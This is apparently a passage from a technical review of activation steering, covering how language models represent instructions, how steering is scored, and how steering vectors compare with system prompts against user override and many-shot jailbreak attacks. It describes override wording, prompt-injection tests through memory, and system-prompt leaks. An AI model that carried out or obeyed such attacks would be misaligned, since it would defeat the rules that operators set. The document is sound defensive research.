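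### Representations that work in combination

An instruction can be easy to read from a model's activations but still hard to remove. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters represent simple tasks. The prompts in each pair asked about the same thing but gave different instructions, such as to name an animal's typical colour or to say whether it can fly. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the instruction correctly identified, more than 98% of the time, which of eight tasks the model had been given.

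They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran the model with a filler token in place of the instruction, copied in activations from a run that had the instruction, and measured how far the correct answer rose in the ranking of possible next tokens. Copying two layers at once often helped more than the two separate effects added together:

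effect(i and j) > effect(i) + effect(j).

For the question about flying, layers 3 and 7 of the small model worked well together but much less well alone. The measure could produce some of this pattern because it was one divided by the answer's rank, so a rise from tenth to fifth adds 0.1, while a rise from fifth to first adds 0.8. But the researchers found the same pattern in the 7-billion-parameter models when they used the tokens' raw scores, which don't have this problem.

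Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which attention heads were active in the smaller models. Different instructions activated much the same heads in the early layers but different ones later. The researchers therefore describe the instruction's representation as a "circuit selector" that determines which later parts of the model handle the question. If formatting rules work in a similar way, changing one layer could have little effect even though the model relies on the representation, so a failed edit at one layer would be poor evidence that the direction doesn't matter. However, the tasks were very simple, and none involved conflicting instructions.

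### A compliance direction that did not respond

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tests whether agents act on instructions that reach them through memory or other untrusted text. In Llama-3.3-70B, Leong removed the 20 sparse-autoencoder directions closest to a "compliance" direction, but every reply still mentioned the tool the model had been instructed to use. The same procedure with features for refusal cut refusals from 78% to 12%, so the procedure can change behaviour.

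A revised version of the paper from October 2026 describes the result as uninformative about whether compliance has a linear direction. The closest of the autoencoder's directions had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the compliance direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Removing one such direction eliminates about 3% (0.17²) of the compliance direction's squared length. The autoencoder failed to capture most of the relevant variation, so most of the compliance direction probably remained. The 50 prompts also consisted of five texts repeated, and a reply that mentioned the tool while declining to use it would have counted as no change.

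Leong also tested directions for the source of a text. In four models, probes identified with 97.5% to 100% accuracy whether text came from the system prompt, the user, a retrieved document or memory. But steering along the direction for source changed none of 1,895 trials across seven models. The probes were nearly perfect at the first layer, which suggests that they were detecting the formatting that marks each source. Leong checked the steering method by steering against refusal, which worked on only two of the seven models, so the null result is also limited.

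### Rules that name what they forbid

The rule against capitals is a negative constraint, and such rules can backfire. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to name the capital of France without using "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model gives the word when nothing forbids it. The chance of breaking the rule then roughly followed

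p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀)).

This gives about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

For forbidden words with P₀ of at least 0.8, the rule lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when the model complied and by 0.19 when it failed. Some of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since the word must still have been likely for the model to say it. The rule made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of all failures, compared with 13% of successes. This fits Stolfo and colleagues' finding that steering vectors meant to suppress a word can make it more likely.

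Successes and failures diverged in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28. In these layers, the MLPs pushed towards the forbidden word, more strongly in failures, while attention pushed against it, more strongly in successes. To test whether these layers matter, Rana took the activation from which the model would answer and replaced it with one from a run without the rule. This had almost no effect up to layer 17. In successes, replacing it at the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38 on average, but an increase there is nearly guaranteed because the model picks its next token from that activation. In failures, removing the rule's influence at layer 24 lowered the word's probability by 0.15, so the rule had been making the forbidden word more likely.

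Removing a rule's representation from these layers could therefore make the model break the rule on one prompt and follow it on another. A steering experiment using the capitals example would be easier to interpret if the system prompt asked for lowercase instead of forbidding capitals.

Rana's results also show that an internal signal can be misleading. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it did so in 93% of successes too, so this pattern does not explain the failures.

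### Reading a rule and removing it

A probe shows that an activation contains some information, but later layers may not use it, as with the injection direction that failed Russinovich's causal test. Steering can also mislead, because a vector may change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't use when it follows an instruction. The vectors for single words and formats probably work this way.

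To help separate these cases in the capitals example, the experimenter could subtract the vector once with the lowercase rule in the system prompt and once with no rule. If the edit removes the rule, the model should write with ordinary capitalisation in the first case, and its output should not change in the second. If it writes entirely in capitals in both cases, the edit is pushing the output towards capitals. To find out whether the direction is general, the experimenter would also compute it from some rules and test it on different ones, such as limits on length or language. Heo and colleagues ran this kind of transfer test on a probe that predicts success, and the probe failed. A transfer test with ablation would be more decisive.

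On present evidence, models probably represent different instructions separately rather than through a single direction for obedience. The probes didn't transfer, the steering vectors that worked were specific to one format or word, and failures on different rules were nearly independent. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, few of them recent, and it doesn't rule out a general direction that stays strong in every reply. But none of these studies found an edit that switches off instruction following in general, the way ablation switches off refusal.

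This makes the broadest version of the fragility argument less plausible, but a particular rule still has little protection. A dishonest host can read the system prompt it receives, and Stolfo and colleagues needed only 20 examples to compute a vector for a word. A defender can also target one instruction, but if the system prompt and the user disagree about capital letters, the vectors for their instructions may be largely the same vector with opposite signs. Adding the system prompt's vector would then set the format of the reply without giving the system prompt any more authority over the user's next demand.

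## How obedience and damage are scored

If a steered model replies in capitals when the system prompt requires lowercase, the steering may have made the model give less weight to the rule. Or it may have damaged the model so badly that it writes "TIDES TIDES TIDES", which reveals little about how the model ranks instructions. Damage can also look like obedience, since a reply made up of commas contains no capitals. A good measure has to distinguish these cases, and most measures in use do so only partly.

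### Checking rules by program

Researchers report two accuracies from IFEval, a benchmark of rules that a program can check. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual rules that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model followed every rule.

Such checks are easy to run and repeatable, but they detect only what they were written to find. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, print replies to a request for a song that criticises Taylor Swift's "We Are Never Ever Getting Back Together" without using the words "Taylor", "Swift" or "Together". The unsteered model broke the rule by quoting the title. The steered model avoided all three words, so a program that searches for them would pass its reply, but the printed lines read more like another break-up song than a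 criticism of the original.

*Control Illusion* checked replies against both conflicting rules to find how often the privileged instruction won. This check also helps to identify damage, because garbled text often satisfies neither rule, while a real change of priority should let the lower-ranking rule win. But a damaged reply can still satisfy one rule. In Zeng's experiment, the reply that used "like" 339 times satisfied the user's rule.

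The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. A damaged model is unlikely to succeed by accident if the attacker wants an agent to send a payment to a particular account, but gibberish may count as a success if the attacker only wants the model to break a rule.

### Three scores and their harmonic mean

Many features are too loose for a program to check, such as whether a reply contains "terms related to apple trees". Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering, used GPT-4o mini as a judge. It rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well the reply incorporates the target concept, how relevant it is to the user's request, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

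overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply that is full of apple trees but ignores the user's question would get 1.33 from an ordinary average. The harmonic mean gives it zero.

The score also depends on when the ratings are averaged over replies. Suppose half the replies mention apple trees and ignore the question, while the other half answer the question without mentioning apple trees, and all are fluent. Averaging each rating first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a harmonic mean of 1.2, although no reply both mentioned apple trees and answered the question. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the safer order, computing the harmonic mean for each reply and then averaging, which gives zero in this example.

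In their later work on suppression, Wu and colleagues reversed the concept score. If s is the concept score, then

suppression score = 3 / (1/(2 − s) + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

For s = 1.5, relevance 2 and fluency 2, this gives 3 / (1/0.5 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.0. Again, a zero on any part gives zero overall. Judges give only whole numbers, so in practice a relevant and fluent reply scores 2 if the concept is absent, still 1.5 if it is slightly present, and 0 if it is fully present. For 20 stricter rules modelled on IFEval, Wu and colleagues computed s with programs and kept model judges for relevance and fluency.

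A low suppression score can mean that the forbidden feature appeared or that the text became incoherent. This is acceptable for a defender, who wants to avoid both. But someone who wants to show that steering makes a model disregard a rule can't use a low score as evidence, because a broken model would also score low. They should use the original formula, with s measuring the forbidden feature. The reply in the worked example would then score 1.8, while gibberish would score zero under either formula.

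Reporting the parts separately avoids the problem. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tests attacks that try to remove a concept from a steered model's replies. It scores the concept and fluency separately, so readers can see how much quality the attacker had to give up.

### Errors of model judges

A model judge may mistake a reply cut off by a length limit for poor writing. AxBench cuts replies off at 128 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. If the judge lowered fluency from 2 to 1 because of the missing ending, an otherwise perfect reply's overall score would fall from 2 to 1.5. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) uses a rewritten fluency prompt that tells the judge to ignore where the text stops. Wu and colleagues allowed 128 tokens for Gemma-2 and 768 for Gemma-3, so some of the difference between the two models' scores could also come from the length limit.

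One rating can also influence another. For instance, clumsy prose can make a judge less likely to rate the concept as present. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) guards against this by requesting each rating in a separate call and instructing the judge to ignore grammar and coherence when rating the concept.

Errors that affect all replies equally tend to hide an effect. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of replies in each direction, and steering raises the true rate of rule-breaking from 20% to 40%. The judge would report

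0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% before, and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% after,

which is a rise of 16 points instead of 20. Errors that depend on the steering are worse, because they can create an effect that doesn't exist. A judge might take mechanical repetition of a word for enthusiasm about the concept, and only steered replies contain much repetition. The best safeguard is to have people label samples of steered and unsteered replies and compare the judge's error rate on each. A single agreement figure, such as the 79% that Gu and colleagues reported, can't show whether the errors are lopsided.

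A trained attacker may also learn to exploit the judge. In *Steerable by Design*, a small local judge supplied the attacker's training rewards, and GPT-5.6 Luna produced the reported scores. Using a separate judge for the scores helps, but the small judge was trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

### The controls a fair test needs

Even a perfect judge can't tell a reader why a score changed. For that, the experiment needs controls.

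| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The unsteered model on the same prompts | Blaming the edit for failures the model already had |
| Random directions of equal size | Crediting the chosen direction with the effects of general disturbance |
| A steering factor chosen on separate data | Reporting a lucky setting as typical |
| Equal tuning effort for prompts and vectors | Mistaking extra effort for a better method |
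| Other instructions that the model should still obey | Mistaking a general loss of obedience for the removal of one rule |
| Attackers who know the defence | Mistaking an unfamiliar defence for a strong one |

AxBench tested 14 steering factors for each concept on ten requests, used five of the requests to pick the best factor, and reported that factor's score on the other five. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* instead reports each concept's highest score across all factors tried. If 14 factors were equally good and their measurement errors were independent and roughly normal, the highest score would overstate the factor's true performance by about 1.7 standard deviations of that error on average.

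Random directions come in several kinds. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) shuffled together the examples with and without the concept before taking the difference in means. The resulting vector contains no information about the concept but still reflects how real activations vary, which probably makes it a stricter control than pure noise. A random control of some kind is essential because random directions alone raised compliance in one of the experiments on rank.

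Equal tuning is harder to arrange. Wu and colleagues tried the same number of settings for each way of training an edit, 72 on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models. GPT-4o mini wrote the system prompts they compared the vectors with, one for each concept. The comparison among vectors is therefore fair, but the comparison with prompts may favour the vectors, since a similar search over wordings might have found better prompts.

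Relevance and fluency capture only part of the damage. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models, measuring IFEval accuracy, safety, bias, mathematics and knowledge. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. Testing in one language can also hide damage. On the smaller model, most methods added the concept about as well when requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish as when they were in English. But relevance fell more than in English for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency fell more for 9. With difference in means, relevance fell by 0.61 points out of 2, compared with 0.27 in English.

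### Vectors that push some prompts the wrong way

A steering vector can have a positive average effect even when it moves some prompts in the wrong direction. For example, if steering moves 70% of prompts by 2 units in the intended direction and 30% by 1 unit in the opposite direction, the average effect is still 1.1 units in the intended direction.

Braun tested steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one kind of behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each set, Braun computed a difference-in-means vector from 250 pairs of prompts and tested it on 500 other prompts. Braun measured how much steering changed the score of the answer that matched the behaviour, minus how much it changed the score of the other answer. Braun calls a prompt anti-steerable if this difference is negative.

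Vectors worked better, and fewer prompts were anti-steerable, when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. The steering vector alone doesn't show how similar those directions are, because it is the average of the differences. For example, differences of (2,1) and (2,−1) average to (2,0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. Differences of (2,4) and (2,−4) give the same steering vector, but it matches each of them poorly, with a cosine similarity of only 0.45.

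More data would probably not solve the problem. For most of the 36 sets, a vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. The vectors were stable, but some were averages of pairs that disagreed. Someone computing a vector for the lowercase rule could check whether the pairs agree before generating any text. However, Braun's test only involved choosing between two answers, so it's uncertain how well the result carries over to rules that a model must follow throughout a reply.

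### A vector that only changed the answer

A vector can outperform every random direction and still not do what its makers think it does. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested whether Llama-3.2-1B could tell if one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered that it followed, which was right when "Bob is a friend of Alice" came after "Alice is a friend of Bob", but wrong when "Alice is married to Alice" came after "Alice is married to Bob".

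Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector from the model's successes and failures. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% when they applied it only to the kinds of problem the model had been getting wrong, but fell from 99.6% to 40.4% when they applied it to the kinds the model had been getting right, with 298 of 500 answers changing to a false "contradiction". The vector apparently made the model more likely to answer "contradiction" whatever the problem.

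Random vectors of the same size did not change the answers, so the usual control alone would have made the vector look specific. But the vector produced the full improvement when applied only as the model wrote its final answer, and no improvement when applied only during the preceding reasoning. Adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction" also had the same effect as steering.

Yuan and Vlachos report inconsistent results for weaker edits. They write that no strength corrected the failures without ruining the mastered problems, but their table lists 100% accuracy on the full benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they chose. If the table is right, the edit may have been too strong.

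For formatting rules, it is useful to compare steering with adding a constant to token scores. If the rule is to write in lowercase, for example, an experimenter could raise the scores of all tokens written in capitals by a fixed amount, without changing the activations. If this broke the rule as often as steering did, and the text was equally sensible, there would be no reason to think that the steering vector had acted on the rule.

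### Backing off when steering is too strong

Kang and Kim try to prevent damage while the model is writing. Their method, DIRECTER, amplifies an instruction by multiplying its tokens' key vectors, which help to determine how much attention those tokens receive, by 100. Before accepting each new token, it compares the steered model's preferred token with the unsteered model's probabilities. It accepts the token only if

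p(steered choice) ≥ 0.5 × p(unsteered choice),

where both probabilities come from the unsteered model. Suppose that model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 and "the" 0.3. If steering towards lowercase makes "the" the preferred token, DIRECTER accepts it, because 0.3 is more than 0.25. If steering instead favours a stray word with a probability of 0.01, DIRECTER halves the number of steered layers and tries again. If every attempt fails, it uses the unsteered choice.

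Kang and Kim tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, using school mathematics problems with rules about the format of the answer. They compared it with SpotLight and with PASTA, which reduces attention to everything except the instruction.

| Method | Format correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
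| SpotLight, tuned | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |

PASTA would score almost as high as DIRECTER if only the format were checked. The format score is even more misleading for SpotLight at its recommended settings, where 98.8% of responses had the correct format but 38.0% had the correct answer. DIRECTER avoided this loss of accuracy, but so did putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no access to the activations.

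On IFEval, DIRECTER raised prompt-level accuracy from 73.5% to 78.8%. GPT-4o mini rated the quality of its text at 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the unsteered model, and human raters also found no loss of quality. Amplifying the instruction raised the average of the two kinds of IFEval accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%, but in a control, amplifying random tokens in the prompt also raised it, to 79.2% (±1.1 points). Some of the gain may therefore not depend on which text the method amplifies.

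These tests did not include conflicting instructions, and DIRECTER's safeguard could block the required output if they did. If the system prompt requires lowercase but a user has got the model to write in capitals, the unsteered model may give "THE" a probability of 0.9 and "the" only 0.05. DIRECTER would then reject "the" because its probability under the unsteered model is too low.

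## Steering compared with system prompts under attack

A company that wants to keep capital letters out of its chatbot's replies can write the rule in a system prompt or subtract a vector for capitals from the model's activations. A user who wants capitals can attack either defence, but only with text. Wu and colleagues compared the two defences under such attacks in the paper that introduced their training method, reference-free preference steering (RePS). They tested the system prompt both before the user's message (prepended) and after it (appended). The steering vector replaced the system prompt, so the steered model had no written rule.

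### How RePS trains a vector

For each AxBench concept, RePS trains a vector on 72 pairs of the replies described earlier. If the concept were writing in capitals, one reply in each pair would be in capitals and the other in ordinary type. The reply in capitals is preferred when the edit adds the vector and dispreferred when the edit removes the vector's direction.

Let L(capitals) and L(ordinary) be the average log-probability per token that the edited model gives each reply. Training tries to increase two quantities:

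Δ⁺ = β⁺ L(capitals) − L(ordinary), computed with the vector added, and

Δ⁻ = β⁻ L(ordinary) − L(capitals), computed with its direction removed.

The loss for each pair of replies is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so it falls as either Δ⁺ or Δ⁻ rises.

The weights β⁺ and β⁻ depend on the unedited model. Suppose it gives the ordinary reply a total log-probability of −10 and the reply in capitals −30. Then β⁺ is the difference, 20, and β⁻ is 1, the lowest value the method allows. When the vector is added, a rise in L(capitals) counts 20 times as much as an equal fall in L(ordinary). Without this weight, training might make too little progress on replies the model would almost never write.

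An earlier method, BiPO, also used pairs of replies but scored each change relative to the unedited model, which tends to keep the edited model close to it. Wu and colleagues dropped this comparison because steering often aims for replies the unedited model would be very unlikely to produce, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. On a test of adding concepts to Gemma-2-9B's replies, vectors trained with BiPO scored 0.217 out of 2 at the better of two layers, and RePS vectors scored 0.892. Vectors trained only to make the reply with the concept more likely (the "language modelling" objective) scored 0.788.

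Wu and colleagues removed features in training with the one-sided ablation described earlier, but in the tests they suppressed features with negative steering factors, which subtract a fixed multiple of the vector and can push an activation well past zero. These edits are also large. They chose the range of factors so that the scaled vector would be roughly as long as a typical activation, which is about the size of the random vectors that broke refusal in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

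### Twenty rules and the programs that check them

To test both methods under attack, Wu and colleagues wrote 20 formatting rules. One was "Use only capital letters", and others required emojis, a reply in Spanish, several email addresses or a fixed closing question. They trained a steering vector for each rule and applied it in reverse to suppress the feature the rule required. The system prompts used for comparison told the model to avoid the same feature.

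A language model rewrote ordinary requests so that the user asked for the forbidden feature. In the instruction-following attack, the user also told the model being tested to ignore instructions against that feature. Even the scores without an attack therefore come from conversations in which the user asks for something the defence forbids.

The suppression score here depends on programs that check for the feature, and some of them are very strict. Under the rule about past tense, one past-tense verb anywhere in the reply counts as full use of the feature and reduces the score to zero. A single blank line between paragraphs has the same effect under the rule about double line breaks.

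The program for the all-lowercase rule has a stranger effect. It measures the share of words written without capitals, which in normal English is most of them. If 85% of the words in a relevant and fluent reply are lowercase, the feature scores 1.7 out of 2, and the suppression score is

3 / (1/0.3 + 1/2 + 1/2) ≈ 0.69.

A reply could score higher only by using more capitals than normal prose does. Such checks apply to all the defences and help to explain why even the better ones score only about 1 out of 2.

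They also make the results for single rules hard to interpret. On Gemma-3-12B, steering worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and particular languages, but less well against double line breaks, the passive voice and the past tense. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first group is further from what the model normally writes, so the training examples provide a clearer signal. The difference is probably also partly due to how strict the programs are.

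In one printed example, a user writing in capitals asked for instructions on wrapping a present "using only capital letters". The steered Gemma-3-12B introduced a guide "using all capital letters" and then wrote it with normal capitalization. The model had evidently processed the instruction, but the vector kept it from writing the guide in capitals. This fits the earlier evidence that format vectors act more on the output than on the instruction.

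### Losses under the instruction-following attack

The differences were largest on Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the four models.

| Defence on Gemma-3-27B | Without override | With override | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepended system prompt | 0.774 | 0.275 | 0.499 (64%) |
| Appended system prompt | 0.815 | 0.135 | 0.680 (83%) |
| RePS steering vector | 0.960 | 0.734 | 0.226 (24%) |

Wu and colleagues chose the steering factors from runs without the override, so they did not tune the steering to this attack. Under the override, the steered model lost almost a quarter of its score. The user's text cannot delete the vector, but it can make the vector less effective.

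On the smaller models, the results depend on the layer. Wu and colleagues steered the two Gemma 2 models at two layers each. Each cell below gives the score without the override, then with it.

| Model and steered layer | Prepended system prompt | RePS steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.843, then 0.774 | 1.039, then 0.808 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.843, then 0.774 | 0.983, then 0.557 |
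| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.924, then 0.561 | 1.124, then 0.952 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.924, then 0.561 | 0.960, then 0.518 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 0.769, then 0.427 | 1.104, then 0.870 |

The paper reports that steering was more robust than prompting on all four models, but the final scores support this only at the better layer. At the second layer, steering's final score was below the prepended prompt's on both Gemma 2 models. On the 2B model, the override also lowered the prompt's score by only 0.069, compared with 0.231 for steering even at its better layer. An operator would have to test several layers before relying on such a vector.

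The training objective mattered less than the choice of layer. Vectors trained with the language modelling objective scored 0.700 under attack on the 27B model, not far below RePS. The comparison did not include random vectors of the same size. The relevance and fluency scores rule out the possibility that steering simply made the output irrelevant or incoherent, but a random vector might also make the model worse at following the user's formatting demand, and so get part of the same score.

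Steering at the better layer lost between 0.17 and 0.23 on each of the four models. The prepended prompt's loss grew from 0.07 on the smallest model to 0.50 on the largest. In a summary for the NeurIPS conference, Wu and colleagues attributed this growth to the models' skill at following instructions: "Better instruction following increases attack susceptibility."

The models differ in more than size. The two smaller ones are from the Gemma 2 family and the two larger ones from Gemma 3, and the Gemma 3 models could write replies six times as long. But the prepended prompt also did worse on the larger model within each family.

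### How strong the system prompts were

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have no separate system role. Their system prompt is text in the same turn as the user's request, and only its wording and position indicate that it has more authority. The experiment therefore measures how well these models follow a written rule when another contradicts it, but not how well a trained instruction hierarchy would protect that rule.

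The wording may also have put the prompts at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote them from a template with an instruction to avoid the feature "even if it doesn't directly answer the question". A model that took this literally would lose points for relevance. The template also had no warning about users who try to override the rule. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, system prompts with such a warning did considerably better than matching ones without it. A company that cared about the rule would probably include one, which might remove some of steering's advantage.

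### Why the appended prompt did worse

Without the override, appending the system prompt worked better than prepending it on all four models, as expected, since the rule is then the most recent thing the model has read. On Gemma-2-9B, the appended prompt's score of 1.220 was higher than that of any steering vector. With the override, the prepended prompt did better. On Gemma-3-12B, the appended prompt fell from 0.815 to 0.171, while the prepended prompt still scored 0.427.

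One possible explanation is the attack's wording. In the example Wu and colleagues print, the user asks for dates in a certain format and tells the model to ignore "all the following instructions" against it. Read literally, this covers a system prompt appended after the user's message but not one prepended before it. If most of the attacks used this wording, the test was harder on appended prompts than on prepended ones, and an attack naming the "previous" instructions might have given the opposite result.

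Wording may not fully explain this, because the appended prompt held up well against another attack whose printed example also told the model to ignore any following instruction.

### Filling the prompt with examples

This other attack, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the user's message with questions and rule-breaking answers to get the model to continue the pattern. For a rule against hashtags, the examples were ordinary advice about chess, laptops and public speaking, with four hashtags after each answer. Wu and colleagues used up to 200 examples. They applied the vector only to the last 100 tokens before the reply and to the reply itself, because the prompts were so long.

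On Gemma-3-12B, steering did about as well as appending the system prompt, and much better than prepending it. Prepending may have done worse because the examples push the prompt further and further from the reply, while an appended prompt stays next to it. Adding examples did not reduce the relevance or fluency of the steered replies any further. Steering was therefore the only one of the three defences that did well against both attacks, but it had no clear advantage over appending the system prompt against this one.

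Appending had a different problem, as the model sometimes revealed the system prompt. In the case shown, Gemma-3-27B received 200 examples, a request for gift-wrapping instructions in capitals, and an appended rule against capitals. The model first acknowledged the rule and promised to avoid capitals. It then repeated the user's question, said it had been told not to answer in capitals, and gave only a short outline of how to wrap a present.

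Wu and colleagues describe such leaks as common with appended prompts but give no rate. A leaked rule about capitals is harmless, though a company's system prompt may contain confidential instructions. A steering vector adds no text that the model could repeat. Users could still work out the rule from the replies if the chatbot never writes in capitals, however often they ask.

### Where prompting still wins

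When users ask for a forbidden topic but don't try to override the rule, a system prompt is a better defence than steering. Wu and colleagues tested this on the AxBench concepts, which are looser than the formatting rules and include topics such as online gambling. Prompting scored higher on every model and at every layer. On Gemma-3-27B, prompting scored 1.258 and RePS steering 1.031. At the worse layer of Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.431 and steering 0.834.

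In the original AxBench study, Wu and colleagues found that prompting also outperformed all the steering methods they tried at adding concepts to replies. RePS narrowed that gap but did not close it on the larger models. On Gemma-3-27B, prompting scored 1.547 and the RePS vector scored 1.269.

Steering also saves almost no computation in practice. In *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025), a blog post by the first author of both papers, Wu calculates that a 400-token steering prompt adds about 0.24% to a typical 7-billion-parameter model's computation when the whole context is 4,096 tokens long. A steering vector adds less, but someone has to train, store and install it. Wu therefore advises researchers always to start with a prompting baseline. Wu's case for RePS is that it resists prompts that override or dilute a written rule.

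Training one RePS vector takes only about five to eight minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, but writing an instruction is quicker. A written instruction can also include exceptions. A company might forbid replies in capitals but still want the chatbot to write "NASA" properly, or to quote a road sign as it appears. A vector that acts on every token has no such exceptions. Real system prompts also tend to contain several rules, but Wu and colleagues tested their vectors one at a time. Five vectors, each roughly as large in magnitude as the activation it is added to, might interfere badly with one another.

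### When the user forbids what the vector adds

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles, so that the defender wants the model to include a concept and the user tells it to leave the concept out. In one example, the steering vector adds references to night-time, while the user asks for places to visit in the United States in November and tells the model not to mention the night. GPT-4o mini added these demands to ordinary requests. The researchers compared steering with a prompt that asked for the concept and was placed before the user's text.

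Getting a model to refer to the night is a harder test for a prompt than keeping something out. Most replies contain no references to the night anyway, so a model that follows neither instruction would pass a test of suppression but fail this one.

Bao and colleagues also compared two ways of applying a vector. A full-sequence vector, the usual kind, edits every token of the prompt and every token of the reply as the model generates it. A prompt-only vector edits only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. It affects the reply only through attention, because the model stores what it computed for those four tokens and uses it to generate each new token.

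They trained the steering factor α together with the direction v, so that nobody has to search for a good factor afterwards. One training step changes the edit αv by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv).

If any of these terms grows with n, the number of entries in an activation, training becomes unstable. If one shrinks to nothing, either α or v stops learning. Bao and colleagues show that the product of the two learning rates should not depend on n. They scale the rate for v as 1/√n and the rate for α as √n.

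Without an attack, prompt-only vectors were slightly better than full-sequence vectors at adding concepts. On Qwen2.5-32B, prompt-only vectors trained on preference pairs scored 1.102, compared with 0.982 for full-sequence vectors and 1.060 for an ordinary prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, the ordinary prompt scored higher than the prompt-only vectors, at 1.075 compared with 0.905.

Under attack, the prompt's score fell sharply, to 0.102 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.080 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.125 on Qwen2.5-32B. On the same three models, full-sequence vectors trained on preference pairs scored 0.737, 0.847 and 0.925, and prompt-only vectors scored 0.457, 0.601 and 0.775. The methods rank in the same order as on Wu and colleagues' largest model, though the task here is different and one of the models comes from another developer.

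In preliminary tests, Bao and colleagues also put the defender's prompt after the user's text, and its score fell to nearly zero. The sample attack they print doesn't mention following instructions, so the wording of Wu and colleagues' attack is less likely to fully explain why appending the prompt did badly.

The model was arguably right to drop the defender's instruction. The defender's prompt and the user's demand were joined into one request, which ended with the demand to leave out the night. The result shows that a vector can keep its effect despite a plain request in the prompt. Whether it should depends on who has authority, which neither the vector nor the joined text establishes.

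### The cost in mathematics

Bao and colleagues also ran the steered models on short versions of two standard tests, one of school mathematics and one of general knowledge. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 forum post, had recommended such tests because steering often degrades a model and many papers either don't measure the damage or underestimate it.

The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, with vectors trained on the language modelling objective. The last column gives the score, out of 2, for including the concept while the user tries to suppress it.

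| Method | Mathematics | General knowledge | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0% | 74.0% | not applicable |
| Prompt | 88.6% | 62.1% | 0.080 |
| Full-sequence vector | 8.6% | 54.2% | 0.791 |
| Full-sequence vector, 80% strength | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.328 |
| Full-sequence vector, 50% strength | 75.2% | 71.4% | 0.124 |
| Prompt-only vector | 68.4% | 55.4% | 0.582 |

The full-sequence vector resisted the attack best but left the model almost unable to do school mathematics. Halving its strength restored most of the model's mathematical ability but removed nearly all the resistance. The prompt-only vector was a much better compromise, though it still lowered the mathematics score by about 25 points, compared with 4 for the system prompt. On general knowledge, it was hardly better than the full-sequence vector.

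Strict grading may explain some of the lost marks. When a vector added programming concepts, the model sometimes wrote a correct program instead of the answer, and the researchers counted this as wrong. But they applied the same rule to prompting, and its scores fell very little. The pattern was similar on Qwen2.5-32B, where the full-sequence vector cut the mathematics score from 97.0% to 6.6% and the prompt-only vector cut it to 78.2%.

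A full-sequence vector edits the model at every step of a calculation, so errors have many chances to enter. Bao and colleagues examined Gemma-2-2B's attention patterns on one request about baking a cake. With the full-sequence vector, some attention heads nearly stopped attending to the words of the request and attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. With the prompt-only vector, the patterns stayed close to normal. This is only one example on the smallest model, but it fits the test results.

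These side effects matter for Wu and colleagues' defence because it also edited every token in their main attack test. Their suppression score can detect irrelevant or badly written replies, but not mistaken arithmetic in fluent ones. Bao and colleagues measured the harm from adding a concept, and subtracting one may do more or less. The harm that accompanies the 0.734 score on Gemma-3-27B will remain unknown until someone runs a mathematics test on a model steered away from capitals.

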